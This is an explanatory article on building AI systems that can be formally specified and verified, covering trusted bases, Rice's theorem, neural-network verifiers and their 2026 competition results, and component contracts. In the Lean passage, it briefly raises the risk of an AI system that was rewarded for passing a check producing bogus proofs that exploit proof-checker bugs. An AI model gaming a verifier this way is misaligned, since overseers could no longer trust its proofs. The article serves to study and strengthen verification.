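# Designing AI systems to be easier to specify and formally verify

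## What it means to specify and verify an AI system

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets an exactly stated requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have applied it to some critical software, including an entire operating-system kernel. AI systems are harder to verify. Most of them today are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training rather than from a programmer. Proofs about large trained networks are mostly infeasible. Some researchers therefore propose building AI systems differently from the start, so that people can write down what the system must do and then prove that it does it.

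### A proof about one small program

For example, a program can compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is negative and x otherwise.

A formal specification is a requirement stated in mathematics or logic precisely enough that a proof can show whether a system meets it. For a program that computes the absolute value of a number x, the specification could be that, for every x, the result is at least zero and equals either x or −x. The first condition alone would not be enough, because a program that always returns 7 would satisfy it.

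Formal verification then means proving that the program, or a mathematical model of it, meets the specification for every input the specification covers. Here the proof handles infinitely many inputs with two cases. If x is negative, the program returns −x, which is positive. If x is not negative, the program returns x, which is at least zero.

The proof holds for whole numbers but not for Java's standard integers. These have 32 bits and run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart, and negating it gives the same negative number. OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact*, a change request for the language's library, calls it "surprising, but true" that Java's absolute-value function returns a negative number for this input. The developers added a second function that stops with an error for that input. They could also have left the program alone and weakened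 the specification to "for every x except the lowest", which would make callers responsible for avoiding that value.

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof or for an input that breaks the specification. The simplest verifier for this example finds the bad input by trying all 4,294,967,296 inputs, which takes a laptop seconds. This verifier is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, and complete, meaning that it settles every question in its class given enough time. But for a program with two 64-bit inputs, the same method would need 2<sup>128</sup> runs, which no computer will finish.

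Some verifiers save computation by tracking only the range of values each expression can take. Suppose x lies between 0 and 10 and a program computes x − x + 1. Such a verifier calculates that x − x lies between −10 and 10, so the result lies between −9 and 11. The verifier is still sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that the result is positive, even though the result is always 1.

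### What a proof rests on

The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to hold of the real system: the specification, the models, the program that checks the proof, the compiler that translates the code for the machine, and the hardware. The absolute-value proof went wrong in its model of integers, and professionals have made the same mistake. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. Jon Bentley had proved the program correct and tested it for the textbook *Programming Pearls*. It finds the midpoint by adding two positions and dividing by two, and on lists of about a billion entries the sum can exceed the largest value an integer variable can hold and turn negative. The error went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same error into Java's standard library, where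 it went about nine years before breaking someone's program. His first fix for the C language also had to be corrected, because it relied on an overflow whose result the language standard leaves undefined.

Later projects stated their assumptions more clearly. *seL4*, the paper on a kernel of 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, states at the outset that the proof assumes the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. The developers have since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs, so users no longer need to trust the compiler or linker, according to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The proof still doesn't cover the handwritten assembly, the boot code or the cache handling, which people review by hand.

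The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a core program called the kernel checks them. In July 2026, the release notes of Lean (2026) described a soundness bug in the kernel, which Patrick Hulin had found with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean described another six days later. Either bug could let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. In September, the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), with a screenshot of Lean accepting a bogus proof. An honest engineer is unlikely to trigger bugs like these by accident, but they are more worrying when the proofs come from an AI system that was rewarded in training for passing the check.

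A specification can also leave something out. In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan tested a proved version of the compression library zlib by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of machine-generated inputs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports two bugs, neither of them in the proved code itself. One let an attacker disable the program, which the specification did not rule out. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that the proof assumes is correct.

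### Testing, interpretability and certification

Testing runs the real system, including its compiler and chip, on some inputs, while a proof covers all inputs but applies to a model of the system. A million random tests of the absolute-value function would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting the bad input. Jeannette Wing points out in *Trustworthy AI* that proof removes the need to try inputs one by one, which nobody can finish when there are too many. But Bloch says programmers must test even a proved program. These views are compatible because proof covers the inputs nobody tried, and tests are a good way to find mistakes in the trusted base.

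Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a system arrives at its output. *Trustworthy AI* lists it separately from reliability and safety, with good reason. Readable code helps people construct a proof, but reading it doesn't prove that it is correct. Experts read the short, clear binary search program for twenty years and missed its error. An exhaustive check can also prove a property of a table with four billion entries that no one has ever read.

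In official certification, a regulator examines a product against a set of rules and permits its use. The regulator may count a proof as evidence, but may also certify a product without one. Researchers use "certified" in a different sense, which involves no regulator. The "certified accuracy" of an image classifier is the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no change up to a stated small size alters the answer. A "certificate" in this field is a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check, and whose existence implies that a property holds.

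### Rice's theorem and what it leaves open

In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A behavioural property concerns what a program does when it runs. An algorithm can easily check whether a program's text has fewer than a hundred lines, but none can decide for every program whether it will ever do something unsafe. This result can seem to rule out formally verifying AI systems.

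The argument relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do this for every program. If a perfect safety checker existed, we could use it to solve the halting problem. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that first runs P and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly if P stops, so checking its safety would determine whether P stops. A perfect safety checker therefore cannot exist.

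*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, walks through this construction to answer a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, who had concluded that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. Their argument is weak because it concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers choose which program to write and can choose one that lends itself to proof. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this reply and assumed that a superintelligence could run arbitrary programs as subroutines. CSER answers that designers could build one that does not. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, criticizes the same paper on different grounds, arguing that Rice's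 theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide that a machine has a trait such as being "contained" or "moral".

There are several practical ways to work within the theorem's limits. A verifier may return "don't know", or a programming language may admit only programs in some restricted form. The programmer may also have to supply a proof with the program, and checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose building AI systems from a finite set of operations, each proven to have the desired property, and combining them only in ways that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems with that property. They want the architecture to guarantee the property because no general method can establish it afterwards for an arbitrary model.

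In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that a safety property can be proved for one fixed system, but applies Rice's theorem to systems that can rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next rewrite. On this view, using a second AI as supervisor does not help, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general. An algorithm could then give lasting certification only to systems that have stopped changing their behaviour, which Gumbau Mezquita calls narrow.

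The mathematics is standard, but the conclusion depends heavily on Gumbau Mezquita's definition of a genuinely general AI as one that can compute anything computable and modify itself without limit. The theorem does not apply if a designer allows only modifications that come with a proof, but the paper counts this as a sacrifice of generality. Both camps thus agree that restricting a system makes it possible to prove its properties. They disagree about whether the restricted system is still worth having. How much useful ability a particular restriction removes has to be measured, because computability theory does not quantify it.

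### Designing for proof

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) contains the best-known early statement of the design idea for AI safety. *AI Magazine* printed the paper in 2015, and it accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. The idea has two parts. The first is to run AI on "verified substrates", foundations such as the seL4 kernel, to eliminate whole classes of low-level bugs beneath it. The second is to give the AI system a "componentized architecture", with separate modules for tasks such as predicting the world, estimating its current state and choosing actions, so that guarantees about the parts combine into guarantees about the whole.

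A hypothetical car shows how guarantees about separate modules can be combined. Suppose that, in daylight, the camera module never overstates the distance to an obstacle by more than two metres, and that the braking module always stops the car more than two metres short of the reported position. Then the car hits nothing in daylight, and proving this doesn't require analysing the two modules as one system. The conclusion is limited to daylight, and any doubt about the camera module, which in a real car is a trained network, also applies to the conclusion.

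Russell and colleagues acknowledged that the field lacked a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs, that designers know an AI system's surroundings only in part, and that the available guarantees for learning algorithms needed prohibitively large samples. For systems that rewrite themselves, they also noted that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a powerful formal system from establishing, in the obvious way, that another system like itself is reliable. The programme is still unfinished, and a decade later *Expert Survey* (2025) listed architectures that support formal verification among the research areas it asked specialists about.

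The same article separates verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). A verification theorem about an AI agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Even with such a theorem proved, the system can fail in practice because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. In the article's example of a wrong requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible can do so by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Verification can't detect this problem because it takes ψ as given.

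In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) named the goal Verified AI and gave a more detailed plan for reaching it. They define Verified AI as AI systems that come with a proof, or something close to one, that they meet mathematically stated requirements. A verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. AI makes each of these hard to provide. A learning system is hard to model because it changes as new data arrives. The environment is also hard to model. In rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that allows for every possible behaviour of other drivers will produce too many false alarms. The property is hard to state because nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian against which to check a recognition module. They suggest specifying the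 behaviour of the whole car instead, for example the distance it must keep from any object.

Their other two challenges are building faster proof and testing engines and, hardest of all, building systems that are correct by construction, where the design process itself ensures that the result meets its specification. Seshia and colleagues argue that work on correct-by-construction design should not wait until the other four challenges are solved, because a method of "design for verification" may make them easier. They also doubt that this approach will be enough on its own. For autonomous driving, they think full correctness by construction is difficult and perhaps impossible, and they would also check the system while it runs and keep a proved backup module ready to take over.

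Designers have since taken four main approaches. The first is to limit the network's operations, size or numerical precision so that proof tools can handle it. The second is to give all or part of the task to a program with explicit rules that people and proof tools can read. The third is to leave the network unchanged and wrap it in formally verified software that checks each action the network proposes and can substitute a safe one. The fourth is to design hardware and software together, so that the proof also covers the machine the system runs on.

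Whether each of these designs makes a system easier to specify is a separate question from whether it makes the system easier to verify. A network whose output can change only slowly as its input changes is easier to prove stable, but this doesn't help define what a pedestrian is. For a chess program, "Never make a move that turns a won position into a lost one" is an exact requirement because the rules of the game define what it means, but proving that a strong program meets it in every position is far beyond any verifier.

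## Verifying a trained network as it stands

The most direct way to get a verified AI system is to train a network as usual and then try to prove something about it. The results of this approach are the baseline for every special design, because restricting a network is only worthwhile if it permits proofs that the standard tools can't find.

A network computes a function f that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Given a network, a set X of inputs and a property of the output, the verification problem is to determine whether f(x) has the property for every x in X. A counterexample is an input in X whose output lacks the property, and anyone can confirm one by running the network once.

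### Bounding the output of a small network

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. A network with one input and two such units might compute

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from −1 to 1.

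The output y is 0 for negative x. It then rises with x until both reach 0.5, and stays at 0.5 because ReLU(x − 0.5) cancels any further increase in ReLU(x). The true maximum is therefore 0.5. Suppose the specification is that y never exceeds 0.6. A person can see from a graph that this is true, but a verifier needs a method that also works for networks with thousands of units.

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, applies the range tracking that failed on x − x + 1 one layer at a time. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. Likewise, x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on the difference is therefore 1 − 0 = 1, which is too large to prove the specification. No input reaches this bound, because ReLU(x) = 1 requires x = 1 and ReLU(x − 0.5) = 0 requires x to be at most 0.5.

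Linear relaxation avoids part of this error by keeping every bound as a function of x. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a unit whose sum z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the lines as

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

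where the verifier may choose any slope λ from 0 to 1. For ReLU(x), l is −1 and u is 1, so the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The network subtracts ReLU(x − 0.5), so an upper bound on y needs the lower line for that unit, λ(x − 0.5). Together they give

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − λ(x − 0.5).

With λ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75. A slope of λ = 0 gives a bound of 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic, and λ = 1 gives 1.5. CROWN, a widely used algorithm of this kind, uses fixed slopes, and its successor α-CROWN tunes them step by step, much as training tunes weights. No slope gives a better bound than 0.75 here. At x = 0.5, the upper line allows ReLU(x) to be as high as 0.75, although its true value is 0.5.

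To prove the specification, the verifier has to split the problem into cases. If x is negative, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 0.5) are both 0, so y is 0. If x is zero or more, ReLU(x) equals x and needs no approximation. The verifier can then take λ = 1 for the other unit and get y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. In both cases y is below 0.6, which completes the proof.

In branch and bound, the verifier bounds the network's output and stops if the bound is tight enough to prove the property. Otherwise it picks a unit and repeats the process separately for the unit's active case (input sum at least zero) and inactive case (input sum below zero). Interval arithmetic and linear relaxation are sound but incomplete on their own, and branch and bound makes them complete, given unlimited time.

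A verifier can also split the range of the input. In the example, interval arithmetic alone succeeds with six pieces: one from −1 to 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.5, and five of width 0.1 from 0.5 to 1, each giving a bound of 0.6. This works well for networks with few inputs. Cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 boxes, which is manageable, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values and would need 10<sup>3072</sup> boxes.

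### Why the cases multiply

A unit is undecided if some inputs in X make it active and others make it inactive. Each undecided unit has two cases, so k undecided units have up to 2<sup>k</sup> combinations of cases. For 300 undecided units, that is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

Verifiers rarely need to check every combination. In the example, two undecided units give four combinations, but one is impossible because x can't be both below 0 and above 0.5. A single split was enough to finish the check. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes the search as a tree. Each branch fixes the case of one more unit, and whenever the bounds rule out a violation at some point, the verifier discards everything below it.

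The number of undecided units depends on X as well as on the network. If x ranges only from 0.1 to 0.4, neither unit in the example is undecided, so y equals x and there is nothing to split. A verifier may therefore handle a large network when X contains only tiny changes to one image, but get stuck on a far smaller network when X covers every possible input.

Verifying ReLU networks is probably slow in the worst case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in any network that has one would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. In 2021 Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is just as hard for networks with a single layer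 of ReLUs.

The argument turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to make every clause true by setting each variable to true or false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(c − a − b) equals 1 if this clause is false and 0 if it is true, so summing one such unit per clause counts the false clauses. The network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which are neither true nor false. To detect these, two more units for each variable x compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the count and all these extra terms zero. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT formula quickly.

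NP-completeness doesn't mean that verifiers fail on most of the networks people care about. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 of the competition's networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables.

Proofs that no counterexample exists can also be very large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that they grow with the number of splits, and so can grow exponentially with the number of units. It proposes proving the property for a smaller, simplified network and proving that the result carries over to the original.

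### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known early success involved a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (Kuper, Katz and colleagues, 2018) reports that general-purpose logic solvers could at the time verify networks of fewer than ten units. Users had to describe each ReLU as an either-or statement, and the solver then worked through the combinations.

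Katz and colleagues' program Reluplex instead treated the ReLU as a basic operation with its own rules. It extended a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, and split a unit into its two cases only when it couldn't make progress otherwise. It could often settle a question with many of the units never split.

The prototype had 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 trained parameters. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The designers used many small networks instead of one large one because of hardware constraints, and Kuper and colleagues observe that this also made verification easier.

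Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. One requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Each property covers a whole region of flight situations, not just those close to one recorded example. The same group later checked four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

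Verifiers have since become much better at handling these networks. In the 2026 competition, three tools answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. One of the three, PyRAT from the French research institute CEA-List, needed only about two seconds for many of the questions. But the networks are still tiny, with only five inputs.

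### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP is the best single source on what verifiers can do, because the organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. The competition is also growing. The 2025 main track had eight teams and 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 questions in all.

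The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and processes thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them, with proofs and counterexamples both counted as "settled". Some of the time limits are averages.

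| Networks | Parameters | Property | Time limit per question | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | stability of the flight | about 30 seconds | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | rules for regions of flight situations | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid models | 4,000 to 680,000 | limited violation of physical constraints | 10 minutes | 68 of 69 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | local robustness | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
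| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | local robustness | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | same label after changes to pixels | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters clearly doesn't determine whether the tool can settle a question. It settled every question about VGG-16 but only three in five about the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 is around 2,000 times their size. Some of the VGG-16 questions let just one pixel vary, which probably leaves few units undecided. Transformers also contain operations other than ReLUs, such as the multiplications in their attention layers, and straight lines fit these less well. The transformers in the benchmark had only two or three layers, and their designers had already replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify.

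The 94% figure is not a success rate for networks in general. A benchmark entered the main track only if at least half of the participants voted for it, and participants have little reason to vote for problems that no tool can solve. But the organisers of several image benchmarks removed the questions that a quick calculation could settle, which left harder ones than average. A new benchmark of 60 questions about image classifiers included many on which α,β-CROWN had previously needed more than 100 seconds or had run out of time after 1,000. In the competition it settled 38 of them.

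Verifiers have bugs too. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a newcomer, Agate, gave 955, which its developer partly blames on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox reports that a property holds when extensive sampling finds no counterexample, a method its developer calls unsound.

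Some benchmarks can't expose such errors. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about vision transformers, compared with the winner's 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all questions with a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored close to 200. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and its result here needs independent confirmation.

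Second place went to Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 questions without a recorded error, but the evidence that it is sound consists of tests. The competition doesn't yet require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check, although the organisers name this as a long-term goal. Until it does, users have to trust the whole verifier. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, so users also have to trust that rounding on the real chip doesn't matter.

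### More kinds of networks and more processors

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, September 2026) extends a verifier to video classifiers, networks that operate on graphs such as power grids, and small errors in a network's weights. The verifier computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from X, then checks whether that set overlaps with the forbidden outputs.

On ACAS Xu, NNV3 shows the usual trade-off between precision and speed. Its exact mode reached the 900-second limit on 17 of 40 questions, while its approximate mode took less than a second on average but left 15 unresolved. With a limit of 30 minutes per video, NNV3 proved for seven of ten four-frame videos of handwritten digits that small changes to the pixels wouldn't alter a classifier's answer. It also proved for 69 of 100 images that a digit classifier would give the same answer if every weight in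 one layer shifted by up to 0.2% of that layer's range, compared with 13 images for an earlier tool.

NNV3 can also prove a form of fairness, that changing only a sensitive attribute would leave a network's prediction unchanged. Tumlin and colleagues trained two small networks on census data, with 24 and 50 hidden units, and NNV3 proved this property for 89% and 87% of the people tested. When the other features could vary as well, by up to 0.10, the shares fell to 22% and 27%.

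For networks that are too large for its other methods, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode. In a test on TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images, the tool ran the network on 9,230 random inputs for each property and estimated a set of likely outputs. With 99.9% confidence, that set contains the output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way. This took about two minutes per property. The result is not a proof for every input, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

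Others are trying to get past the memory limit of a single graphics processor. Linear relaxation has to store the weights and the coefficients of all the straight lines. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided this load between two processors using two techniques from the training of large models. When they split both the weights and the coefficients, peak memory on each processor fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But their program then had to fall back on interval arithmetic for some of the units, and for a network with six layers the bounds were off by more than 700. Splitting only the weights left the bounds unchanged and cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks.

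Neither technique helps much with branch and bound. In one test, the network's weights took up 1.5 megabytes, while the adjustable slopes for all the cases took up about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights saved nothing. The paper concludes that future work should divide the slopes instead. The tests used only two processors, and more memory would not reduce the number of cases.

Elsaleh and colleagues reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check when it answers several similar queries about one network. Their program stores the combinations it has already ruled out, which made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. This is useful in practice, but in the worst case each additional undecided unit doubles the work, which outweighs even a 1.9-fold speedup.

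### Language models and safe behaviour

These tools are far from being able to verify current language models. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the vision transformers. Language models also use attention and produce text one piece at a time, feeding each piece back in as input, and NNV3 doesn't yet support either. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and also found that scaling to large and complex models remains unsolved.

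Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to language. It uses questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, along with generated paraphrases, and a language model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 4,000 parameters then has to recognise the question from those numbers. For each original sentence, the verifier checks that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all the paraphrases.

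The winning tool settled all 1,080 of these questions, finding counterexamples to 662 and proving the other 418. The proofs cover only the small network. They also depend on the language model converting sentences sensibly, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. A counterexample may also be less worrying than it seems, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence.

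About two thirds of the questions in the main track are broadly about whether the network keeps its answer throughout a small region. The most widely studied version is local robustness, the property behind certified accuracy. It requires that no change of at most ε to a given input alters the network's correct answer. For the vision transformers, ε was 1/255, which allows each colour value to change by up to one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

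Without local robustness, an attacker can change a classifier's answer with alterations that nobody notices. But local robustness is far from enough for safe behaviour. A classifier that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust around every picture of a cat. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of their test images correctly. A proof about small changes to one image also doesn't apply to the next image the camera takes. For a chatbot, it's unclear what local robustness would even mean, because words have no equivalent of a slightly brighter pixel.

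The ACAS Xu properties, the stability of the drone and the limits of the power grid come closer to what people mean by safety. Their inputs and outputs are physical quantities or a few advisories, so engineers could write down what the network must do. Nobody has managed to write such a property for most of what people want from a general AI system, so a faster verifier would have no property to check.

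## What makes a system easier to specify

Whether engineers can write down a requirement depends mostly on what the system's inputs and outputs represent, and designers can choose some of those inputs and outputs.

### Distances, pixels and consequences

The requirements that are easiest to specify concern physical quantities, as in the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. A rule about an aircraft directly ahead can be written as a range for each of the neural network's five inputs and a condition on its output.

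A camera also supplies numbers, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing on its own. To require that a network recognise every pedestrian, an engineer would need a formula that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all others. That formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and engineers train networks because nobody knows how to write one. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes the same point about recognising a car. Requirements about text are no easier to write, because the same sentence about a lethal dose can help a nurse protect a patient or help a poisoner, so no list of forbidden phrases defines "harmful".

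This partly explains why so much verification research is about local robustness. A specification for an image classifier should cover the images its camera will produce, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is usually no precise definition of that set. Researchers approximate it with small regions around the training images, and local robustness is easy to state for those regions.

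Other requirements concern effects on the world. "The two aircraft never collide" refers only to physical quantities, not to the network's inputs and outputs. Whether it holds depends on how quickly the pilots respond, how sharply the aircraft turn and what the other aircraft does, so engineers need a mathematical model of all this. They have decent models of aircraft, but nobody has a model that could show that a chatbot's advice won't damage a user's health. In the thesis for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, Ammann (2026) proposes using AI to help with such modelling.

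### Contracts between components

A self-driving car involves all three kinds of requirement, but not every part of it does. If engineers divide the car's software into parts that exchange quantities with clear meanings, such as the distance to an obstacle in metres, they can write exact requirements for some parts without defining what counts as a pedestrian.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) places such interfaces on a scale from the lists of numbers inside a network, which people can hardly read, through graphs and causal models, to symbols with fixed definitions. Symbols are the best basis for a specification, but someone often has to define them by hand. Dividing a system into modules isn't enough on its own. Chiatti and colleagues observe that companies typically assemble AI systems from separately designed modules with no guarantee about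 the whole system, and that errors spread from one module to the next.

A contract for each part is meant to prevent this. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard definition, in which a contract is a pair (A, G) of assumptions and guarantees. A component fulfils the contract if G holds whenever its surroundings satisfy A.

Suppose one component assumes that its input i is at most 2 and guarantees that its output o is at most i. A second component takes o as its input, assumes that o is at most 1, and guarantees that its own output p is at most o. Since o never exceeds i, the second component's assumption holds as long as i is at most 1. The pair's contract therefore assumes i ≤ 1 and guarantees p ≤ i. This contract doesn't mention o, so someone using the pair doesn't need to know what happens inside it.

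Incer and colleagues' software, also called Pacti, does such calculations automatically for linear inequalities. It can also take a contract for the whole system and one for some of its parts, and compute the quotient, which is a contract for the missing part. When the missing part is a trained network, engineers can use this to derive a requirement for it that they couldn't have written directly.

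### A detector and a planner

Incer and colleagues apply this to a car approaching a crosswalk. A trained detector reports whether it sees a pedestrian, another object or nothing. A planner then chooses one of three driving programs to match.

The contract for the whole car covers distances d from 1 to 10. For pedestrians, it requires the car to obey its safety rule with a probability of at least 0.99(1 − 0.1d). The required probability falls from 0.891 at d = 1 to zero at d = 10. These numbers are illustrative, since a car that breaks the rule in one case out of nine would be unacceptable.

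Let r be the share of pedestrians that the detector recognises. From a model of the planner, Incer and colleagues calculated that if r is at least 0.6, the car obeys the rule with a probability of at least 1.58r − 0.622. To meet the contract for the whole car, it is enough that

1.58r − 0.622 ≥ 0.99(1 − 0.1d), or r ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d.

The detector must therefore recognise about 96% of pedestrians at d = 1 and about 71% at d = 5. Beyond about d = 6.7, the formula gives less than 60%, so the planner's minimum of 60% applies.

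Nobody had to define a pedestrian in terms of pixels to get this result. But to check whether a detector reaches the required score, engineers have to choose test images and have people mark the pedestrians in them. A detector could recognise 96% of pedestrians in a test set of sunny streets and almost none at night. The planner has a full specification because its inputs are three possible labels and its driving programs have exact rules, whereas the detector has only a score to reach on the chosen test set.

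The calculation also treats each new image as an independent chance to recognise the pedestrian. A detector that misses someone in a dark coat will probably miss them in the next image too, so the true probability of an accident could be much higher.

### The embedding gap and Vehicle

Even when every quantity has a physical meaning, the network usually receives it in another form. A distance in metres, for example, is typically rescaled to a number between 0 and 1. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about meaningful quantities with proofs about a network's numbers.

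Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that can be "yes" or "no", which the programmers encode as 0 and 1. Allowing exactly these two values makes the verifier consider separate cases, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs. Engineers therefore usually allow everything from 0 to 1, but the verifier may then report a counterexample at a meaningless value such as 0.97.

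Vehicle is a language for writing the requirement once, in meaningful units. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car that must stay on a straight road six metres wide in a crosswind. They assume that the wind changes by at most 1 per time step and that the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25 metres. A small network receives the current and previous sensor readings, measured from the middle of the road, and outputs a change u in the car's sideways velocity. The requirement for the network is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the middle,

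−1.25 < u + 2 × current − previous < 1.25.

The numbers follow from the road's width and the assumed limits on wind changes and reading errors. With steady wind and no steering, the car would move as far sideways in the next step as in the last one, which would take it to 2 × current − previous. Steering adds u, and a change in the wind adds at most 1. An error of up to 0.25 in each reading can shift the prediction by up to 0.75, because the current reading is doubled. The car therefore ends up less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the middle, which is still on the road.

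Daggitt and colleagues first prove in Agda, a language for writing proofs, that any controller that satisfies the inequality keeps the car on the road. Vehicle then translates the inequality into the numbers the network uses. Finally, a verifier called Marabou proves that the trained network satisfies the translated version. Neither Agda nor Marabou could easily do all of this alone. The largest networks that anyone had verified purely inside a proof assistant such as Agda had a few hundred units, and network verifiers can't check the rest of the program.

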